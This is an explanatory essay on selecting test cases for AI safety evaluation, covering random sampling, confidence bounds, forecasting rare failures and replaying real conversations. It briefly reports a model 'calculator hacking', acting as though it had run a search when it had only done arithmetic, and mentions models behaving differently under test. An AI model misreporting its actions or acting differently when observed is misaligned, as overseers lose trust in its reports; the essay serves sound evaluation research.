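# Choosing Test Cases for AI Safety Evaluation: Random, Informative and Adversarial Selection

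## What a test case can be evidence for

A safety evaluation is a set of trials to learn whether an AI model behaves in harmful or unwanted ways. Developers, governments or outside researchers give the model inputs, such as questions, instructions or simulated tasks, and score each response. Most evaluations today test large language models, which generate text, and agents that use these models to act, for example by running code or sending messages. Developers consult the results before they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them as well.

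An evaluation covers a very small part of what a model will meet in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against the billions that deployed language models process daily. A conclusion about safety therefore generalizes from tested cases to untested ones, and how far it can generalize depends on how the evaluator chose the test cases. Two bodies of theory are relevant to that choice. Confirmation theory, a branch of the philosophy of science, deals with when an observation supports a hypothesis and how strongly. Sampling theory, a branch of statistics, covers what we can infer from a sample about the population it came from.

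### Cases, scores and distributions

A test case is one input or scenario together with the rule that scores the model's response. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) uses slightly different terms, calling the individual question a "test item" and a single attempt at it a "trial". The definition includes the scoring rule because the rule determines which responses count as failures. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter grader that flags borderline responses raises the measured rate of harm even though the model hasn't changed.

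Graders also make mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ideal criterion, a correct verdict on every response, from the judge, the person or program that stands in for it. When failures are rare, a small error rate in the judge can cause a large relative error in the result. *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the expected reported failure rate as the true rate times the share of real failures the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless responses times the share of those it wrongly flags. Suppose a model fails on 1 input in 1,000, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless responses. The expected reported rate is then about 11 failures per 1,000, eleven times the true rate.

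The deployment distribution, P(x), gives the probability of each input x when the model is in real use, and the test distribution, Q(x), gives its probability in the evaluation. The two can differ greatly. For example, half the prompts in a test might ask for something dangerous when one real request in a hundred does.

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same input can produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. Each input therefore has its own per-input failure probability, f(x), the chance that a fresh response to it is a failure. A failure rate is an average of these probabilities over a stated distribution:

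failure rate in deployment = Σ P(x) f(x)

failure rate in the test = Σ Q(x) f(x)

These sums depend on the model only through f. Two evaluators who test the same model on different mixes of inputs can report different failure rates and both be right. If they sample only one response per input, they can also both miss a failure that their own test inputs can trigger, because each response is a single draw from f(x). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found queries for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

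### The quantity behind the number

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity to be estimated, as distinct from the number an evaluation reports. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its score is usually a percentage. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two estimands for that score: performance on those questions and performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second carries more uncertainty because, as NIST explains in its overview of the report, the selection of questions adds another source of variation.

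Safety decisions often also depend on the failure rate in deployment, and "similar questions" may not resemble real use at all. Even a mismatch in difficulty matters. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) sets out formally that if a benchmark's mix of easy and hard items differs from the mix of interest, the score averages the same differences between models with the wrong weights. Kaur gives the extreme case for safety testing, in which all the failures come from a kind of input that is very rare in the test but makes up almost all of deployment. The test would then probably give a clean result, with no failures observed, even though the model fails constantly in use. Without some assumption that links the test distribution Q to the deployment distribution P, a clean result on Q puts no upper limit on the failure rate under P.

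A failure rate is therefore incomplete without the distribution of cases it applies to. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with automated driving, where engineers specify the geography, weather, roads and traffic in which a system is to operate. A safety claim applies to those conditions, and extending it to others requires further evidence. For chat assistants, the conditions include the product and its users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's models misbehave per 100,000 turns of conversation. They used ChatGPT traffic and left out business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models and any conversation with a file attached, and they describe their estimate as a rate for that subset of use.

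### Rates, existence and universal claims

People use safety evaluations to support three kinds of claim. A rate claim is about how often the model fails, for example that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. An existence claim is that some input makes the model fail. A universal claim is that no input of a certain kind makes it fail.

Different kinds of claim can appear close together in developers' own documents. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 had "high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests", which is a claim about a rate over a test distribution. Of another model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", a jailbreak being an input that gets past a model's safeguards. The second statement reports that a search found nothing, though a hurried reader may take it to mean that no such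 jailbreak exists. That stronger, universal claim needs an argument about how good the search was.

One reproduced failure proves that some input causes a failure and refutes the claim that none does. Reproduction matters because a single bad score may come from a careless judge or a fault in the test software. It also matters because a useful claim about all inputs has to allow for rare failures. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so the claim that no input could ever produce a failure is false of nearly every model and not worth testing. A useful claim sets a threshold, for instance that no input of this kind has a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 responses. One bad response is some evidence against that claim but could be bad luck. If the claim were true, the chance of three bad responses in ten fresh attempts at the same input would be at most about 1 in 8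 billion.

The same failure is very weak evidence about a rate. Suppose a tester finds a string of odd characters that makes the assistant fail half the time, and that one real request in a billion contains it. The tester has shown that the failure rate in deployment is at least P(x) times f(x), or 1 in 2 billion, which is consistent with the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The string may be a symptom of a broader weakness that ordinary users will also run into, but the string alone does not establish that.

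A low failure rate also does not rule out failures. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 satisfies the claim "fewer than 1 in 1,000" but will still produce about 500 failures in a million requests. At a failure rate of one in a million, a million independent requests produce one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. For harms where a single occurrence would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one failure is the more important quantity. Angell and colleagues equate it with the expected number of failures in a footnote, but this approximation works only when the expected number is well below one.

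Clean results are harder to interpret than failures. The AI safety textbook section *Limitations* explains that tests can confirm that a model has some capability or behaviour, but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one. A clean result may mean that the fault is absent or that the test failed to bring it out. For example, GPT-4 at first appeared unable to play Minecraft, until researchers connected it to suitable supporting software. Still, inconclusive evidence can be weak or strong, and judging the strength of a given result requires a way of measuring evidence.

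### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. Take two hypotheses about a model, "unsafe" and "safe", each with a definite meaning, such as a failure rate of 1% against a failure rate of zero. Before the test an evaluator holds prior odds between them. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the model is unsafe, divided by the probability of that result if the model is safe. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds after the test:

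posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The probability that a model is unsafe, given a test result, depends on the prior odds as well as on the strength of the evidence. If the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the result is four times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe", the posterior odds are 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80% that the model is unsafe. With the same result, an evaluator who starts from odds of 1 to 99, because only one model in a hundred of this type has the fault, ends at 4 to 99, a probability of just under 4%.

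Each result of a test has its own likelihood ratio, and a pass and a failure can differ greatly in strength as evidence. If unsafe models fail a test 80% of the time and safe models fail it 20% of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 4. A pass has a ratio of 20 to 80, or one quarter, which changes even odds that a model is unsafe to 1 to 4. If unsafe models fail a second test 4% of the time and safe models fail it 1% of the time, a failure again has a ratio of 4, but a pass has a ratio of 96 to 99, which hardly changes even odds. Comparing the two tests only by what a failure would show could therefore make them seem equally good.

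The ratio also depends on the procedure. Kaur considers a testing campaign that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and from 90% of safe ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1 whether it succeeds or fails, so neither result distinguishes the hypotheses, although a 90% success rate looks impressive on its own. Ratios from separate tests can be multiplied only if the results are independent given which hypothesis is true. In that case, two results with a ratio of 4 each turn even odds into 16 to 1. Two rewordings of one prompt will tend to fail together, so the second adds less evidence than the first.

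The same scheme applies to existence claims. If a procedure always reports a reproduced failure when a model is capable of the behaviour, and mistakenly reports one 1 time in 1,000 when it is not, then a report has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Saying that a result "settles" a claim is shorthand for saying that its likelihood ratio is large enough to outweigh any reasonable prior odds against the claim.

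The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad an error would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should approve release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If the prior odds are even, the whole evaluation must supply a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or lower to justify release.

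### A million requests and a thousand tests

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that will handle a million requests. One percent of them, 10,000 requests, fall into a risky category because they concern hazardous chemicals, though most users have innocent reasons for asking. A failure is a response that gives workable instructions for making a poison. The company can afford to run and score 1,000 tests.

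Suppose the assistant fails on 1 in 100 risky requests and never on anything else, but the company does not know this. The failure rate in deployment is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, so about 100 failures are expected over the million requests. If the company draws its 1,000 tests at random from expected use, about ten will be risky requests, and the chance of seeing any failure is about 9.5%. A clean result therefore has a probability of about 90.5% if the fault is present and is certain if it is absent. The likelihood ratio is about 0.9, so if the company started with even odds that the fault was present, a clean result would leave those odds nearly even.

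If the company instead draws all 1,000 tests from the risky category, it should expect about ten failures and is very unlikely to miss the problem. But the measured failure rate will be about 1%, a hundred times the rate in deployment, and the company will have learned nothing about the other 990,000 requests.

There may also be one strange phrasing, expected once in the million requests, that makes the assistant fail every time. Jones and colleagues note that one-in-a-million queries matter when a deployment handles a million queries. A thousand random draws from expected use have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including that phrasing.

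Four rules for choosing the 1,000 tests have serious defenders. Random selection samples cases from the distribution of inputs expected in deployment, so the results support a confidence bound on the failure rate. Informative selection picks the cases whose results would differ most between rival hypotheses about the model. Coverage spreads the cases over many kinds of input, including kinds that rarely occur in use. Adversarial selection looks for the inputs most likely to make the model fail.

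Advocates of random, informative and adversarial selection disagree on four questions. The first is whether deliberately chosen cases can be used to estimate the failure rate in deployment. The second is how much can be learned about the model, and how much only about the search, when a determined search finds no failures. The third is whether a low failure rate from a random sample still holds once some users try to cause failures. The fourth is what any test case can be evidence for if the model behaves differently under test, or if its developer has already trained it on the cases.

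## The case for drawing cases at random from expected use

An evaluator who wants to know how often a model will fail in deployment can collect requests like those users will send, run the model on a random sample of them and count the failures. The main attraction of this procedure is that the evaluator needs no theory of why the model fails. Because each request has a known chance of being selected, the evaluator can use the sample to estimate the failure rate across the whole collection.

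### Design-based inference

The argument comes from survey statistics. In the 1920s statisticians either drew samples at random or used purposive selection, picking units by judgment so that the sample resembled the population in known respects. The International Statistical Institute accepted both methods at its 1925 meeting in Rome, according to Brewer, a historian of the dispute, but random selection became obligatory over the next two decades. A large part of the reason was Neyman (1934), *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*.

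In Neyman's main example, the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to keep a sample of the 1921 census because the original sheets were going to be destroyed. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample matched the national averages for a few known quantities, such as the birth rate. Their method assumes that any other quantity, such as income, varies linearly with the known ones. Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate for the whole country and found that the relationship was far from linear, in which case the method generally gives a biased estimate.

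Neyman's alternative was to divide the population into groups, called strata, and to draw at random within each. The resulting estimate is right on average, and its validity "does not depend upon any arbitrary hypothesis concerning the sampled population". The only condition is that the sample include units from every stratum. Neyman added that probabilities and standard errors do not apply without random selection, because chance then plays no part in choosing the sample. This reasoning is now called design-based inference. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* defines it as inference from the sampling distribution, which is the spread of results over all the samples the procedure could have produced.

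The same reasoning works for a language model. If the evaluator draws inputs with their deployment probabilities P(x), the chance p that a test fails is the failure rate in deployment. The share of failures in n such tests equals p on average, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a failure rate of 1% and 1,000 tests, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. Neither the average nor the standard error depends on which inputs fail, even if all the failures are in Portuguese or in conversations longer than 50 messages.

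By contrast, a test set that an expert writes to match the mix of topics in real use is a purposive sample. It gives the right failure rate if failures depend only on topic, but may not if they also depend on conversation length, which the expert did not think to match.

Requests can have different chances of selection in a random sample as long as those chances are known, because weights can then correct for deliberate oversampling. Neyman also advised taking many small units rather than a few large ones, for example 3,000 instead of 30. For model tests, this favours 3,000 separate conversations over 30 conversations with 100 variants of each, because variants of the same conversation tend to pass or fail together.

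### The model-based objection

Some statisticians think this reasoning is wrong to base its probabilities on the random draw. In *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, Royall observes that estimating a population total means predicting the values nobody has measured. In one sample, 32 American hospitals discharged about 3.1 patients per bed in a month, so one would predict about 1,240 discharges for another hospital with 400 beds. Few people would make the same prediction for a hospital in France, and Royall points out that they would be just as reluctant if a random draw had left the French hospitals out of the sample. The prediction depends on a belief that the unmeasured hospitals resemble the measured ones. In model-based inference, statisticians express that belief as a statistical model and derive the estimate and its error from it.

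Another well-known attack comes from Basu (1971). In *The Circus Example*, a circus owner needs the total weight of 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Old records show that Sambo, a middle-sized elephant, was of average weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random sample and an unbiased estimate. They compromise on a plan that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900 (Clyde, *In Search of Basu's Elephants*).

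The standard design-based formula, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, divides the selected elephant's measured weight by its probability of selection. Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the true total is 200 tonnes. If Sambo is drawn, the formula gives about 4.04 tonnes for the whole herd. If any other elephant is drawn, it gives 19,600 tonnes. Both estimates are far from the true total, even though the average over many repetitions is exactly 200 tonnes.

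The story is a good argument against treating unbiasedness as the only standard, and against using selection probabilities unrelated to what is being measured. It barely weakens the case for equal-probability draws from expected use. If each elephant had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, the same formula would multiply the measured weight by 50, as the owner originally wanted to do.

Royall's argument is harder to answer. In the earlier example, a company can run 1,000 tests on an assistant, and 1% of real requests are risky. A random sample will contain ten risky requests on average, but five or fewer about 7% of the time. The design-based error margin averages over all the samples the company might have drawn, although the company can see which one it did draw. A clean sample with only four risky requests is weaker evidence than the standard calculation implies, and the company should allow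 for that. According to Royall, model-based work settled the same issue for surveys. Analysts who sort a sample into groups after drawing it should calculate the error from the group sizes they got.

Defenders of random selection reply that statistical models are easy to get slightly wrong. *The Evolution of the Use of Models in Survey Sampling* (2022) describes 1983 simulations by Hansen, Madow and Tepping in which a small error in the model led to an important bias in the estimate. Royall accepts that any such model is an approximation and, as protection, recommends samples that match the population on known characteristics. Royall also has no objection to drawing at random, which guards against unconscious bias, but disagrees with its defenders about what justifies the inference afterwards.

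For AI evaluation, the difference matters most when evaluators apply results from one period to a later one. A random draw from last month's requests supports a conclusion about all of that month's requests without any assumption about the model. Extending that conclusion to next month's requests is a prediction in Royall's sense, and it depends on next month's users behaving like last month's.

### What a clean random sample shows

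Safety tests often end without a single failure. Suppose that each of n independent random draws fails with probability p. One draw passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability

(1 − p)^n

To get an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, the evaluator finds the value of p at which a clean result would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

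If n random draws produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 3,000 draws with no failures, the exact formula gives 0.0998% and the rule of three gives 0.1%.

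| Clean random draws | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | about 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the general version in 1934. If k of the n tests fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of 5%:

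Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. Setting k = 0 gives the zero-failure formula. One failure in 3,000 draws raises the bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%, and two raise it to about 0.21%. An evaluator who also wants a lower bound usually splits the 5% between the two ends, which makes the upper bound 0.12% after 3,000 draws with no failures.

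The 95% means that evaluators who always calculate bounds this way will set them below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is under 0.1%, because that probability also depends on the prior odds. 3,000 clean draws have a probability of 5% if the failure rate is 0.1% and are certain if it is zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1/20. The regulator who needed a ratio of 1/100 would have to see about 4,600 clean draws for the same two failure rates.

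The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge catches only half of them, 3,000 clean verdicts give an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of detected failures, so the bound on the full failure rate is 0.2%.

Random variation in a model's answers is less of a problem for this method than it may seem. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. That is right if the conclusion concerns a particular prompt. If the aim is to estimate an overall failure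 rate, however, the budget is better spent on new prompts. With n randomly drawn prompts and m responses to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

Var(f)/n + E[f(1 − f)]/(nm)

The first term reflects how much the failure probability varies from prompt to prompt, and the second reflects chance variation in the responses to a given prompt, averaged over prompts. For a fixed total of nm responses, the second term stays the same, and the first is smallest when each response comes from a different prompt. The evaluator needs to use the same settings as the deployed product. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with changing verdicts rose from 5% at temperature 0 to 24% at temperature 1.

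### Testing by operational profile

Software engineers have used random selection from expected use for decades. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described the method in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An operational profile lists the operations that a system performs, with the probability of each in real use. Engineers build it in stages, from types of customer and user down to individual operations. They then draw test cases according to those probabilities, so the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in the field. If they have to stop early, they will already have run most of their tests on the operations that people use most.

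In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of sampling film reviews to test DistilBERT, a small language model that classified them as positive or negative. Their samples ranged from 50 to 800 cases. At 200 cases, simple random sampling was among the better methods for estimating the model's accuracy, but it was poor at finding errors. On a set of 50,000 reviews, it found about 22 errors per run, as expected from a model that gets 11% wrong, while a method that favoured reviews on which the model's confidence was low found about 79. Errors were common enough for 200 cases to give a useful estimate, but serious safety failures can be many thousands of times rarer.

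### The objection from rarity

By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about three million tests without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million, and three billion to show that it is below one in a billion. Two papers from 1993 raised this objection about software for uses such as aircraft control, where the target may be one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Three billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

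Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates this low. They also rejected the popular workaround of running several separately written programs side by side and multiplying their failure probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and checking that would itself require an impossible amount of testing.

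*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses degrees of belief to work out what failure-free testing shows about future reliability. If an engineer initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A thousand hours without a failure give only an even chance of a second thousand. If we count requests instead of hours, a company that has run 1,000 tests without a failure has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through the next million requests without one. An engineer who was already confident in the system would calculate a much higher probability, but mostly because of that initial confidence and not because of the tests.

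The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they meet the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

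Language models are much easier to test than cars, because a developer can run many copies at once and most conversations finish within minutes. A large developer can afford to run hundreds of thousands of random tests, which is enough to detect failure rates of around 1 in 100,000. The objection still holds for harms so serious that a single case in billions of requests would matter.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

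One reply to the objection is that pass-or-fail scoring discards information. Two prompts may both produce a refusal even though the chance of a harmful answer was one in a billion for the first and one in fifty for the second. Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities and used the highest ones to forecast failures across many more prompts.

1. Draw m prompts at random and measure the failure probability p of each one.
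2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores. If a score ranks i-th out of m, about i/m of all prompts score at least that high. Call this share S.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares: ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

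Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts. The worst has a failure probability of 1 in 10⁴ and the tenth worst has one of 1 in 10⁶, and for simplicity the fitted line passes through both points. Because the line is straight in the scores, the exponent shrinks by the same factor, here 4/6, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast exponent is therefore about 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would thus have a failure probability of about 1 in 60. Sampling one response to each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown no failures.

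The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns, including the Gumbel distribution. Under a Gumbel distribution, the probability of exceeding a high value x is approximately exp(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants, so the logarithm of this probability is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the way language models improve with more training, and then tested whether it fitted, but they did not prove that it must apply.

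For the main test, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all intended to draw out harmful information. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the tested model would give one specific harmful answer, which a computer can calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating any text. They then used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest probability in a larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

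The forecasts were less accurate across all the set sizes tested, with 72% within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even large relative errors could be small in absolute terms. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction for a safety decision. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

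A smaller experiment measured something closer to what an evaluator would want to know. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full responses to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would elicit that information more than half the time.

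The method gives up part of the appeal of random selection. The prompts are still a random sample, but the forecast is model-based in Royall's sense, because the straight line is a statistical model of prompts that nobody has drawn. The forecast can work only if the rare failures are more extreme versions of the near misses in the sample. If a strange phrase triggers a failure through an unrelated mechanism, the ten highest scores may contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves, and that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which prompts were sampled.

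They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when users adapt to the model. Their prompts came from a language model following a fixed instruction. The experiments therefore support forecasting from a small sample to a larger one of the same kind, but they do not show whether an evaluator can obtain a sample that resembles real use.

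### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get such a sample from their own records. OpenAI researchers described this approach in December 2025 in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, and Williams and colleagues tested it on a larger scale in June 2026. They picked user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations at random, giving each an equal chance of selection. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and had the new model write the next response. They then used a language model grader to check the responses for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the two rates of misbehaviour.

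OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

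Williams and colleagues compared the replays with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts in 7. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the replays correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

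The replays did not clearly predict rates better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which takes much less work. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and the researchers' preregistered test found no overall advantage. Where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. That comparison favours them, however, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when the change is large, and nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much. The replays are most useful as a warning that something has changed.

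The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, which removes any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained, and they came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In the notation used earlier, the sample had P(x) roughly right, but the replay changed f(x).

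This problem is worse for models that act through tools, because a new model cannot safely repeat a task on live systems. The researchers had another language model simulate the tools' replies for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, and records of past tool use, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

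Outside evaluators do not have access to a developer's records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations with five OpenAI models. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. As in Royall's French hospital example, the draw was random, but from a population that differed from the one of interest.

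The rarity objection applies even to very large samples. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in a million replays. Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than counting a known one, because someone has to notice it first. For the 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.0004% on the rate of a known behaviour that never appeared. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 0.003%, a threshold nearly seven times higher.

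## The case for choosing the cases that best separate rival hypotheses

Random selection tests each kind of request about as often as it occurs in real use, and most real requests reveal little about safety. In the example of the company with 1,000 tests, a clean result on random requests was weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. If the company runs the same number of tests on risky requests, where the faulty assistant fails 1% of the time, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Advocates of informative selection therefore advise evaluators to write down the rival hypotheses first and then pick the cases on which their predictions differ most.

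This advice depends on the fact that some observations support a general claim much more strongly than others, even when all of them agree with it. Philosophers of science worked out why in a long debate about the raven paradox.

### The raven paradox

In the 1920s, the French philosopher Jean Nicod proposed that for a law of the form "every A is B", an A that is B confirms the law and an A that is not B refutes it. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, named this Nicod's criterion and added that anything that is not an A is irrelevant. Under this criterion, a black raven confirms the law that all ravens are black, a white raven refutes it, and a white shoe is irrelevant.

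Hempel pointed out that "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe is an instance of the second statement. If evidence for a statement is also evidence for any equivalent statement, then a white shoe confirms that all ravens are black. Hempel called this assumption the equivalence condition and thought it unavoidable, because otherwise whether a scientist could rely on a law would depend on how it was worded.

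Safety claims raise the same puzzle. "The model refuses every harmful request" is equivalent to "every request the model complies with is harmless". A helpful answer about cooking pasta is an instance of the second claim, so it seems to be evidence that the model would refuse to help a poisoner.

Hempel accepted the strange conclusion and tried to explain why it seems strange. One example is the law that all sodium salts burn yellow. If a chemist holds an unknown substance in a colourless flame, sees no yellow, and then finds by analysis that the substance contains no sodium salt, the result supports the law, because the analysis could have refuted it. If the chemist holds a piece of ice in the flame instead, the result adds nothing, because everyone already knows that ice contains no sodium salt, so no flame colour could refute the law. The pasta question is like the ice because the tester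 already knows that the request is harmless, so no reply to it could break the rule about harmful requests.

Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, found that this sensible explanation contradicts Hempel's own formal theory. In that theory, evidence that confirms a hypothesis by itself still confirms it when combined with any background knowledge, so knowing that the substance is ice could not cancel the support. Probability theory avoids this problem because it distinguishes "not black and not a raven" from "not black, given that we already knew it was not a raven".

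### The Bayesian resolution and its critics

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum published the first probabilistic solution to the raven paradox in 1940. According to Hempel, her solution allowed that a non-black non-raven supports the law that all ravens are black, but less than a black raven does, because there are far fewer ravens than non-black things.

A short calculation shows the size of the difference. Suppose somebody draws one object at random from everything there is. Ravens make up a share v of all objects and non-black things a share n, and both shares are the same whether or not the law is true. If the law is false, a share p of ravens are black. The likelihood ratios in favour of the law are then

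black raven: v / (pv) = 1/p

non-black non-raven: n / (n − (1 − p)v)

With p at 0.95 and a billion non-black things for every raven, the first ratio is about 1.05, while the second exceeds 1 by only 5 parts in 100 billion. These ratios multiply across observations, and Fitelson and Hawthorne calculated that 100 black ravens favour the law about 169 times as strongly as 100 non-black non-ravens if p is 0.95, and about 37,649 times as strongly if p is 0.9. A black raven supports the law more strongly when the rival hypothesis predicts more exceptions, so the strength of the evidence depends on the rival as well as on the law.

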